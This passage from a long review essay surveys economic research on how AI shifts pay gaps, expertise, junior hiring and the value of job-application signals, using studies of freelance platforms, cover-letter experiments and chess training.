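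If each worker is better at a different task, as X and Y are, AI's effect on the gap between them depends on which task it takes over. AI that does the lower producer's strong task widens the gap from the start. AI that does the lower producer's weak task narrows the gap until that worker catches up, and then puts that worker ahead. In this second case, a study that measured only the size of the gap could find no change even though the workers had swapped places.

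The gap between the weak and strong workers above widens only when measured in units of output. Proportionally, the strong worker produces 2.25 times as much as the weak one without AI and 1.5 times as much with it, however good the AI becomes. The proportional gap widens again only if $\rho$ is below 0, meaning that each task is a bottleneck for the other.

Benzell and Myers think the model explains why most experiments have found compression. It predicts compression when workers' skills are positively correlated and the AI is better than the weakest workers but not the best. They found a correlation of 0.61 between verbal and mathematical test scores among 1,618 Americans in a long-running survey, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. The AI in most experiments also met the second condition, but METR's tests show that this is becoming less common,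 at least in coding.

The first condition may also fail inside a single company. Companies tend to hire people of similar overall ability, so an employee who is better at one task is likely to be worse at another. The correlation between skills can then be negative within a company even though it is positive in the population, so the results of a trial at one company may not hold for the country.

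In this model everyone knows when AI is better than they are, so AI can never make anyone worse off. The model therefore can't reproduce the losses of the weaker Kenyan business owners. It also holds the workers, the job and all prices fixed, so by itself it makes no prediction about pay.

### Expertise and the number of people who have it

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both spent much of their time on routine tasks that software later took over. Software took mostly the easier parts of the accounting clerks' job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

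Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that workers must be able to do every task in their occupation that machines don't do, and that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one. If a machine takes over an occupation's hardest tasks, more people qualify for what is left, and competition lowers pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. Part of an accounting clerk's pay therefore reflects positional value, because it depends on how many other people can do the job.

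Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They estimated the expertise each task required from its vocabulary, counting rare words specific to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs of expertise. Relative pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks, while pay rose and employment fell in those that lost inexpert tasks. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

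Computers changed expertise requirements by removing whole tasks. AI can also simplify the tasks that people keep. Two models from 2026 add this simplification to the theory and reach opposite conclusions about inequality.

### A model in which simplification narrows pay

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model the whole American labour market in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), choose among 93 groups of occupations and learn on the job. A survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979 supplies data on their skills, jobs and wages. Language models rated the skills that each of 19,530 tasks requires and how far AI could speed up, take over or simplify it.

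Workers who lack the skill for a task do it less productively. If someone falls short of the requirement in one skill by $d$ steps on a seven-point scale, their productivity is multiplied by

$$e^{-0.044\,d^2}$$

Being one step short of the requirement lowers productivity by 4%, two steps by 16% and three by 33%. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, someone who was three steps short becomes 25% more productive, someone who was one step short becomes about 4% more productive, and someone who already met the requirement gains nothing. The form of the equation therefore guarantees that simplification helps the least qualified most, and the data determine only the size of the effect.

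In the moderate scenario, AI saves about 25% of working time on average and can do 22% of tasks by itself. When a skill requirement changes, it most often falls by one step. The ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th then falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. The ratio falls by 13% with slower AI progress and by 33% with faster progress.

Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Most of the increase in average wages comes from time savings (22%) and automation (8%). Simplification lowers average wages by about 3%, because workers build less skill when their tasks are easier.

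Verbal skills lose the most value. Each extra point of verbal skill reduces a new worker's benefit from AI by the equivalent of 0.8% of wages, whereas manual and mathematical skills keep more of their value. Althoff and Reichardt apply this to college degrees, and predict that engineering and architecture will gain relative to other subjects while law, political science and philosophy lose. Most people with high verbal skills would still be better off than without AI, but their skills would give them less of an advantage.

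These results assume that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt also use surveys from 2024 to estimate the cost of using AI, which they put at 28% of output for workers with the lowest learning ability and 22% for those with the highest. With these costs included, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. For pay to become that much more equal with almost no average gain, many higher earners would have to take a pay cut. The forecast of higher average wages therefore depends much more on these costs than the forecast of narrower gaps does.

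The model has no unemployment. People whose occupation shrinks always find another, though switching costs them the equivalent of a 29% wage loss. The model also leaves out income from capital. Althoff himself calls the work "the more optimistic case" in a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

### A race between productivity and scarcity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, build a simpler model of average pay in 923 occupations. In the model, AI raises pay in an occupation by making its workers more productive, and lowers it by letting more people qualify. They again use language models to rate how much expertise each task requires with and without AI.

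For the average occupation, they estimate that AI saves 17% of working time and makes another 11% of the country's workforce able to do the job. The time savings grow steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of newly qualified people also grows at first, but falls sharply above about the 90th percentile of expertise. Very few people are close to qualifying as aerospace engineers, for example, so making the job somewhat easier qualifies hardly anyone new. AI could automate a similar share of university teaching assistants' tasks, but this would make almost another 30% of the workforce able to do their job.

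When only entry becomes easier, pay rises at the bottom, because workers leave for better jobs and employers must compete for those who remain. It falls in the middle and hardly changes at the very top. When only productivity rises, the best-paid occupations gain most. When both happen, the productivity effect is larger, and inequality between occupations rises.

| | Althoff and Reichardt | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
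|---|---|---|
| Inequality measured | Between all workers | Between occupations' average pay |
| Change in the 90–10 ratio | −24% | +9% |
| Change without easier tasks or entry | Slight rise | +22% |
| Who gains most productivity from time savings | Roughly equal across wages | High-expertise occupations |
| Elasticity between occupations | 1.57 | 5 |
| Workers' skills | Five kinds, growing with practice | One scale, fixed |

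The elasticity in the table measures how readily buyers switch from one occupation's output to another's when prices change. It accounts for much of the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger show that, if pay elsewhere stays the same, the proportional change in an occupation's pay is roughly

$$\frac{(\sigma-1)\,g-n}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is this elasticity, $g$ is the productivity gain, $n$ is the number of new entrants as a share of the current workforce, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. When $\sigma$ is high, an occupation that becomes more productive can sell much more without cutting its price by much, so its workers keep most of the gain. With an average productivity gain of 17% and $\sigma$ at 5, pay falls only if entrants add more than 68% to the workforce. With $\sigma$ at 1.57, it falls if they add more than about 10%.

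The lower value has better support. Althoff and Reichardt took the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, while Hosseini and Lichtinger describe 5 only as a standard value. A higher value makes some sense for their 923 narrow occupations, because the work of one kind of accountant is a close substitute for the work of another. But Hosseini and Lichtinger also use the same 5 in a second version of their model with only 94 broad groups.

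Still, a lower elasticity would not prove Althoff and Reichardt right, because the models also differ in whom AI makes more productive. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main result excludes the effect of employers replacing workers with AI altogether. When they include it, AI can greatly increase or reduce inequality, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well.

In both models, licences also do little to keep people out. In the second version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, which isolates the effect of easier entry, the number of lawyers eventually more than doubles and their pay falls by about 17%. The model includes barriers to entering licensed professions, but they shrink in proportion to retraining time. In practice, a bar association can keep requiring the same degree and examination however quickly AI teaches people the work. If it does, lawyers could remain scarce and also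 keep the productivity gain.

### Signs of simplification, and missing junior jobs

Some evidence suggests that AI is lowering skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt examined the wording of American job advertisements and found that demand for expertise began to fall after 2022 in occupations where they predicted more simplification. By early 2026, each extra standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a 0.4 standard deviation fall in their index of expertise. Employers may be asking for less expertise, but the advertisements don't show whether less qualified people got the jobs.

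They also point to radiologists. From 2016 to 2024, employment of radiologists in the United States grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all workers, while their pay grew by 30%, compared with 37%. Simplification would produce rising employment with slower pay growth, but so would rising demand for scans combined with a larger supply of doctors. This is therefore weak evidence about AI.

According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, two other studies offer more direct support for the importance of expertise. A study of job advertisements in 39 countries found that advertised pay rose where automation increased the expertise an occupation required, but not where automation reduced it. A study in Brazil found that AI in production increased employment among young and low-skilled workers by helping them with complex tasks.

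The American evidence on young workers suggests the opposite. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 companies through their online résumés. They counted a company as having adopted AI if it advertised for people to integrate the technology into its work. Junior employment at these companies began to fall sharply in early 2023 relative to other companies, according to the abstract for a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Senior employment was largely unaffected.

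However, companies that advertise for AI integrators are unusual and may have been reorganising for other reasons. Early 2023 was also only a few months after ChatGPT's release, which is very little time for it to have changed hiring on a large scale.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The November 2025 version put the relative decline at 16% after accounting for other changes at each company. It also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists with it, and that employers had mainly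 changed how many people they employed rather than how much they paid them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They were responding to critics who suggested that higher interest rates caused the decline.

Meng and Chen (2026) raise a harder objection in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They found a similar pattern in public data, where employment of people aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by about 16% after allowing for changes in other industries and among older workers. But the same calculation gives a fall of about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–2009 recession, long before generative AI. Young workers in these industries seem to be vulnerable to many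 kinds of shock.

In the earlier periods, exposed industries lost older workers too, but recently the number of older workers in them seems to have held steady or grown. This difference is consistent with AI being a cause but doesn't establish it. The size of the decline is also uncertain. A second public survey, which records occupations, showed a fall of about 12%, but giving small groups of workers as much weight as large ones reduced the estimate to 2%, which could be due to chance.

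Studies elsewhere disagree too. Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no decline in early-career employment linked to AI adoption, and another study in which companies that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. French data showed less hiring of young people in exposed jobs but also fewer terminations, which suggests that those already employed were not losing their jobs faster.

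Even so, the American evidence fits poorly with models in which simplification brings less expert workers into better jobs. The occupations that AI should have opened up have, if anything, become harder for beginners to enter. Young graduates are not the same group as low-skilled workers, so older people may still be moving into these occupations from lower-paid work. But Autor and Thompson's theory suggests a simpler explanation. If AI takes over the easy tasks that companies used to give to juniors, the remaining work requires more expertise, and fewer beginners qualify.

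Neither model of the whole labour market can produce the pattern that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found, in which young people fail to get jobs while pay hardly moves. In both models, anyone who wants work finds it at some wage. The models may describe where the economy settles after many years, but people looking for a first job in the meantime could do badly even if pay eventually becomes more equal. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that reaching 80% of the long-run effect of easier entry would take nine years.

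### Falling pay in Beijing's most exposed districts

Pay did appear to adjust in Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It measured each neighbourhood's exposure to AI as the share of work advertised there in 2018 that AI could affect, then compared advertised wages before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, advertised wages were about 17.5% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The estimate for 2024 was about 10% lower, and could be due to chance.

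The share of highly skilled jobs in the most exposed neighbourhoods had surged since 2021, while the wages advertised for those jobs had fallen. The researchers attribute this to simplification, as AI made tasks such as coding and copywriting easier, and to crowding, as educated people kept arriving to compete for the valuable work that was left. This is close to what Hosseini and Lichtinger's model predicts when entry becomes easier and productivity does not rise.

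A fall of 17.5% in a year is suspiciously large, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Advertised wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had already peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies, and a property slump followed. The study controls for both and for the pandemic, but all three hit some of the same districts. A second method gave a similar result but failed the study's check that wages had been moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Advertisements also show what companies offer new recruits, not what existing employees earn.

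Workers crowding into the same tasks could affect wages even if AI replaces nobody. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI purely as a tool that changes which tasks people can do. In this model, wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, while productivity depends more on the tasks that too few people can do. Better AI can therefore raise productivity while either raising or lowering inequality.

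### Owners of data and computing power

All of these models compare workers with each other. AI may also move income from workers to the owners of the computing infrastructure it runs on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay will depend less on how much skill a task requires than on how easily its results can be measured. As AI takes over measurable tasks, competition pushes their price towards the cost of the computing they use. Work whose results are hard to measure stays well paid only until someone finds a way to measure them.

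*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument that an expert can charge extra because there is only one of them, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI. But copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, while people's weaknesses differ, so a well-matched team of people can still beat a more capable AI. On this view, an expert's skill keeps more of its value if it covers something that both AI and colleagues lack.

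AI's owners may not receive everything workers lose. If several companies sell equally good AI at close to what it costs to run, most of the benefit goes to their customers. Owners of computing power gain if chips or electricity are scarce, and owners of data gain if they have records that competitors can't get. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect data owners to gain, since computing power has grown much faster than the supply of data, and AI may need data about the particular business it works in. The customer support company had such data in its best workers' chats.

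*Uneven Growth*, by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, reaches a similar conclusion about automation in general. Automation raises the return on wealth, which goes mostly to people who are already wealthy, and can leave wages at the bottom stagnant. The wage ratios above would not show the gain to owners of wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers receive 60 of an economy's income of 100 and owners receive 40. AI raises the total to 140, of which workers receive 66 and owners 74. If most of the workers' extra 6 goes to the lowest paid, pay becomes more equal, but the owners' share of income rises from 40% to 53%.

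## Freelance job applications: when anyone can write a good one

An employer hiring a stranger doesn't know how productive that person is, although models of pay usually assume that employers do. The employer has to infer ability from a *signal*, something observable such as a degree or a tailored letter. A cover letter is of little use to an employer except for choosing between applicants, so nearly all its value to the applicant is positional. AI can therefore improve every letter without making the average applicant more likely to get the job.

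### Why a costly letter can be informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a signal can work even if it produces nothing. It only has to cost able people less than it costs others. Suppose that being taken for able is worth 10 to any applicant and being taken for less able is worth nothing. Each unit of effort on an application costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. Employers treat anyone who puts in at least $e^*$ units as able. Only able workers will make that effort if

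$$10-e^*\ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 10-3e^*\le 0$$

so any level between 3.33 and 10 separates the two groups. If the level is 4, an able worker who makes the effort comes out 6 ahead. A less able worker would lose 2 by copying them, and so doesn't try.

If AI cuts both costs to zero, everyone gains 10 by reaching any level employers set, so no level separates applicants. Lower costs alone would not cause this, because if AI cut both to a tenth, any level between 33.3 and 100 would still separate them in theory. But a letter can only be tailored so far, and once everyone can reach that limit with little effort, tailoring no longer works as a signal.

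Losing the signal doesn't always hurt able workers. Suppose employers without a signal treat everyone as average, so that if a share $s$ of applicants is able, each applicant gets $10s$. With the signal, an able worker keeps at most 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. Able workers therefore lose most when few applicants are able, but they are better off without the signal if more than two-thirds are, because they no longer spend effort proving themselves.

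### A minute and a half of writing, worth $26

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied signalling on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of this period, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool that writes a proposal with one click.

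To measure the signal, the researchers had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood its goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that was almost identical to another by the same worker received no points for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

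In those years, a proposal that scored one SD higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value such proposals, because the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer on their application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. General quality earned no clear premium without tailoring. That fits Spence's model, since a worker can reuse one polished letter in many applications, but tailoring takes new effort every time.

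By spring 2024, the value of making a proposal one standard deviation better had fallen to about $15, and higher scores no longer predicted good ratings. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and they tended to score lower the longer a worker spent on them.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell which ones were tailored to the job. But they couldn't infer from a tailored proposal that the worker had made an effort. The remaining $15 suggests that the signal had weakened a great deal but not disappeared, perhaps because many people still wrote their own proposals.

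### A simulated market without the signal

Much else changed on the platform after ChatGPT. The average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, for example, and AI may have changed which jobs employers posted. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort $e$, which costs them

$$C=\frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}$$

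where $a$ is their ability. The same effort therefore costs an abler worker less, as in Spence's model. Employers see the price, the proposal and facts such as the worker's reputation and country, and hire whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

The researchers estimated workers' abilities from their choices. If someone didn't make an extra effort that would have improved their chances, the researchers inferred that the effort was hard for them. By these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Reputation, country and time of application together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so an employer who ignored the proposals would know very little about how able each applicant was.

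Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with proposals that cost nothing to write and so carry no information.

| Outcome | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability | −19% |
| How often employers hire workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus their costs) | −4% |
| Employers' surplus (value of the work minus pay) | Up by less than 1% |
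| Total surplus | −1% |

These are simulated effects of losing the signal alone, not a record of whom employers hired after ChatGPT's release. The simulation leaves out any effect of AI on the work itself. The simulated employers also can't respond by setting a test or calling an applicant's previous clients, as real employers might.

Without informative proposals, workers compete mainly on price. More able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they find it harder to match low bids. Those with both the highest ability and the highest costs do worst, and employers hire them 24% less often. Employers end up about even because they get weaker workers but pay them less. The total loss is small because most of what the most able workers lose goes to other people, so the 1% figure understates the loss to workers whose income depended on standing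 out.

### One-click proposals and handwritten ones

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers whose membership plan included the platform's AI writing tool with workers whose plan did not, using 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. Employers could not see who had used the tool.

The tool made proposals much more tailored, especially for workers who had tailored theirs least before. Using it also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would get in touch from about 7% to 10.6%, although this estimate is imprecise. The benefit of having access faded after two months, even though proposals stayed just as tailored. This is unsurprising, because employers can learn to discount a signal that many applicants can produce.

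The discount also affected people who wrote their own proposals. Workers used the tool for only 17% of applications, yet across all applications the link between tailoring and hearing from an employer fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer fell by 79%. Cui, Dias and Ye explain this with a model in which an employer who sees a proposal of quality $h$ expects the worker's ability $q$ to be

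$$E[q\mid h]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\bigl(h-\mu-A\,g(h)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is average ability, $\tau^2$ is the variance of ability, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of luck in writing, $A$ is how much AI improves a proposal, and $g(h)$ is the probability that a proposal this good had AI help.

Suppose that average ability is 0, ability and the noise in proposal quality each have a variance of 1, AI adds 1 to quality, and half of workers have it. Before AI, an employer who saw a proposal of quality 2 would expect an ability of 1. Now there is a 68% chance that AI helped, and the employer expects only 0.66. A worker who reached 2 with AI would have reached 1 alone, and employers would have estimated their ability at 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.16. For a worker who reached 2 unaided, it falls by 0.34. Better proposals are more likely to have had AI help, so employers lower their estimates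 most for the best ones.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals, and it might favour AI prose, which would make the scores less meaningful after ChatGPT. They checked a small sample against human readers and found good agreement. Cui, Dias and Ye's results also address this concern, because they measured tailoring by counting the words that a proposal shared with the job post, and the signal weakened on that measure too.

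Editing an AI-written proposal may still improve a worker's chance of an offer. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of these proposals within a minute. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer on one, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, which is about half the average chance of 0.6%. Workers probably spend more time on proposals for jobs that suit them, so the editing itself may not be the cause.

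### Cover letters for Dutch employers

A freelance proposal takes a minute or two to write, and the employer can look up the worker's past ratings. Graduates applying for a first job write longer letters and have less of a record. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, ran two experiments on such applications. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities spent about an hour writing a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random group could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter without knowing who had used it.

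ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 SD on average, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p < 0.10). Weaker letters improved more than stronger ones. But recruiters were no more inclined to invite students for an interview if they had used ChatGPT. The letters improved mainly in their openings and closings, while the invitations depended mostly on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. Students often asked ChatGPT for help with the passages about their motivation, but recruiters did not rate those passages clearly higher. ChatGPT removed more than a third of language errors but also introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

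This suggests that a letter can keep some of its value as a signal if it contains information the AI doesn't have, such as why the applicant wants the job. But an applicant could answer a current model's questions about their reasons and then have it write a convincing account of them.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of the letters. Some knew only that some of the letters had AI help, and had to say which. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Other recruiters learned which letters had help. They didn't mark those letters down, but they rated the best unaided letters higher than the recruiters who had to guess did, and were more likely to invite the writers. Disclosure therefore seems to restore some of the reward for writing well. But the experiment used only 12 letters, and only two of the unaided ones were in the top third, so the result may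 depend on those two.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues use a model based on the first experiment to estimate that the loss of information could make matching between graduates and employers up to 0.8% less efficient. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, but the models make different assumptions and cover different markets, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Able people who wrote badly

The pessimistic reading of these studies, that AI has made hiring less fair to talented people, assumes that the old letters picked out the right people. In Spence's model they do, because able workers have a lower cost of writing. But suppose a strong programmer writes slowly in a second language, at a cost of 3 per unit, while a weak programmer is a fluent native speaker with a cost of 1. The same levels of effort would still separate them, but the employer would hire the wrong one.

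Some evidence suggests that this happened. In 2021, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton ran an experiment on another freelance platform, where most workers' first language was not English. They gave some jobseekers software that corrected spelling and grammar in their résumés. According to Cui, Dias and Ye's summary, those jobseekers had better employment outcomes, and the people who hired them were no less satisfied. If bad grammar had been a reliable sign of bad work, those employers should have been less satisfied.

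Galdin and Silbert's model can't capture this benefit because it infers ability from the effort people put into applications. A brilliant programmer who hated writing would count as less able, and if AI helped them win more jobs, the simulation would treat this as a less able worker displacing a more able one. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports the inference on average, but there could be many exceptions, and the ratings cover only workers who were hired.

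The two sets of results are compatible if different parts of a letter carry different information. Correct English was a weak sign of programming ability, so employers lost little information when software provided it. Tailoring showed that an applicant had read the job post and briefly thought about it, which predicted good work. Tools that write the whole proposal remove the same language barrier as tools that only fix grammar, but they also remove this evidence of effort.

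*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease the mistakes evaluators make. Cui, Dias and Ye report that in the paper's experiment with job applications and start-up pitches, this access made employers and investors less accurate. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, these evaluators knew which applicants had used AI.

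### Work history, tests and trials

If letters are less informative, employers can rely more on other signals. The clearest evidence that they have done so is in Galdin and Silbert's figures. Before ChatGPT, a one-SD better reputation score, which the platform calculates mostly from past work, was worth as much to employers as a $28 lower bid. By 2024 it was worth $46, an increase of about $18, while the value of tailoring fell by about $11. Cui, Dias and Ye found a much smaller shift. A worker's rank by past reviews became about 5% more important for hearing from an employer and no more important for getting an offer.

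This may be partly due to longer lists of applicants rather than less trust in letters. The platform lists applicants roughly in order of reputation, so when twice as many people apply, employers are less likely to reach the bottom. Whatever the reason, the shift favours established workers. A well-tailored proposal had been one of the few ways people who had never won a job on the platform could make up for having no record, and their share of applications rose from 12.5% to 20.7%.

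In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs, or short trial contracts in which someone does the first 10% of a job before the employer commits to the rest. These methods measure ability more directly than a letter does, and could help the able programmer who writes badly. But interviews take the employer's time as well as the applicant's. Ten-minute interviews with 63 applicants would take more than ten hours, for a job that typically pays about $108. The employer therefore needs a shortlist first, which brings back the problem of newcomers without a record. There is also little sign that small employers have started screening harder, as the share of jobs with at least one interview stayed flat in the months after the writing tool arrived.

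Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that letters used to show interest in the job as well as quality. Nobody could write 200 tailored letters in a week, so a tailored letter suggested that the applicant really wanted the job. A limit on applications could restore this part of the signal, because each application would use up a chance to apply elsewhere, even if AI wrote it. Freelancer.com already has such a limit. When it launched the tool, free members could make six bids a month, but members who paid $8.95 could make 100.

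Academia has a similar problem, because committees often judge young researchers by written work that AI can now help produce. In *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, Wang (2025) models how research assistants compete for doctoral places. AI helps more of them produce strong work, but the number of places is fixed. If AI raises the number of strong candidates for 20 places from 40 to 80, each one's chance falls from 50% to 25%. Polished routine work also becomes weaker evidence of who did the thinking, and Wang calls passing off AI's effort as one's own "effort laundering". He expects supervisors and committees to give more weight to original ideas and to work they have watched someone do, and he proposes oral examinations and checks on whether candidates can reproduce their results. His argument is theoretical and includes no data on actual admissions.

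### When clients stop paying for skill

If employers still wanted the most skilled workers but couldn't identify them, better tests would solve the problem. But in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) find signs that clients may also care less about skill. They followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a platform similar to Freelancer.com, from 2021 to early 2026. For each quarter, they predicted how many contracts each worker would win, using the worker's self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They calculated how much each of these four parts of the profile contributed to the prediction, and compared fields that are highly exposed to AI, such as translation, with fields that are not, such as music production.

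After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three signs of skill to predicted demand fell by 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year of data, the changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%. The contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for workers in the most exposed fields fell by about 7%, so much of the fall in the contribution of skill may reflect that drop in demand.

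Two further comparisons are more convincing. Workers with strong signs of skill had always won more contracts than workers with weak ones, and in the most exposed fields this gap shrank by about 6% more than in unexposed fields, and by 10% in the final year. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers, by about 8% in the final year, although the shift over the whole period could be due to chance. The researchers had hourly rates and most profile details only from March 2026, so they may have missed some earlier changes.

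Easier profile writing can't explain all of this, because degrees and records of satisfied clients also contributed less, though they are as hard to earn as before. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make workers' output more alike, in which case paying extra for the best worker makes less sense. Reputation became more valuable in the Freelancer.com data, but those data covered only coding jobs and ended in July 2024. Perhaps clients still saw large differences between programmers after they had stopped seeing them between translators.

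If clients can't tell who is good, a skilled translator can offer a free sample or a short trial. But these will do little to justify a higher rate if the client believes, rightly or wrongly, that a cheaper translator with AI would produce the same text.

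## Chess and mathematics: what happens to status when machines match the best

Unlike translators, chess players don't risk losing clients to cheaper rivals who use AI, because their moves have no practical use. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and free chess programs now play far better than any person. People still enter tournaments and follow the world championship because they want to know who is the best human player.

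Skill at chess is therefore almost purely positional. Chess federations measure it with Elo ratings, in which only differences count. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76 at any level of play. If an engine coached both players and each improved by 300 points, the stronger one would still score 0.76.

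Human competition survives because players may not consult an engine during a game. The ban does society very little harm, since people outside the game don't need better chess moves. It also protects the existing ranking. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared chess between people, between engines, and between people who had engines to help them. Success with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well a person played alone. Different people would probably win tournaments that allowed engines, so top players have good reason to support the ban whether they care about the game or only about their own rank.

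### Training with an engine

Players can use engines to train between games. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Because the computers spread gradually, the researchers could compare players who already had access with players who did not. Access improved players' results because computers could stand in for human training partners, who were scarce. But computers were an imperfect substitute, because people who trained with them missed out on the odd mistakes that humans make and so did not learn to exploit them.

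Free feedback from modern engines seems to have widened gaps in skill, although cheap computers might have been expected to narrow them by helping players who live far from a good club and have few partners. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI? Self-Selection, Skill Gap, and the Hidden Costs of AI Feedback*, followed about 52,000 players on Lichess, a website where anyone can have an engine analyse a finished game. Stronger players asked for analysis more often, were more likely to ask after a loss, and benefited more from it. Analysing losses improved later play, but analysing wins did not. If the stronger of two players gains 50 rating points more than the weaker, a 200-point lead becomes 250 and the stronger player's expected score rises from 0.76 to 0.81.

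Most of this evidence comes from games against computer opponents, because Lichess does not report who requested the analysis of a game between two people. As a check, Riedl and Bogert measured the accuracy of 3,000 players' moves in their first 50 games against humans. The total number of games analysed made no clear difference (estimate 0.02, standard error 0.02). The estimate for analysed losses was 0.15 in the fullest model, with a standard error of 0.07, but only 0.09 in a simpler one, a result that could be due to chance. The players also chose which games to analyse, and those who study their losses are probably keen to improve in other ways too.

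The change came much more abruptly in Go, an older and more complex board game. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative positions, and judged each move by comparing its effect on the player's chance of winning with that of the move the program would have played.

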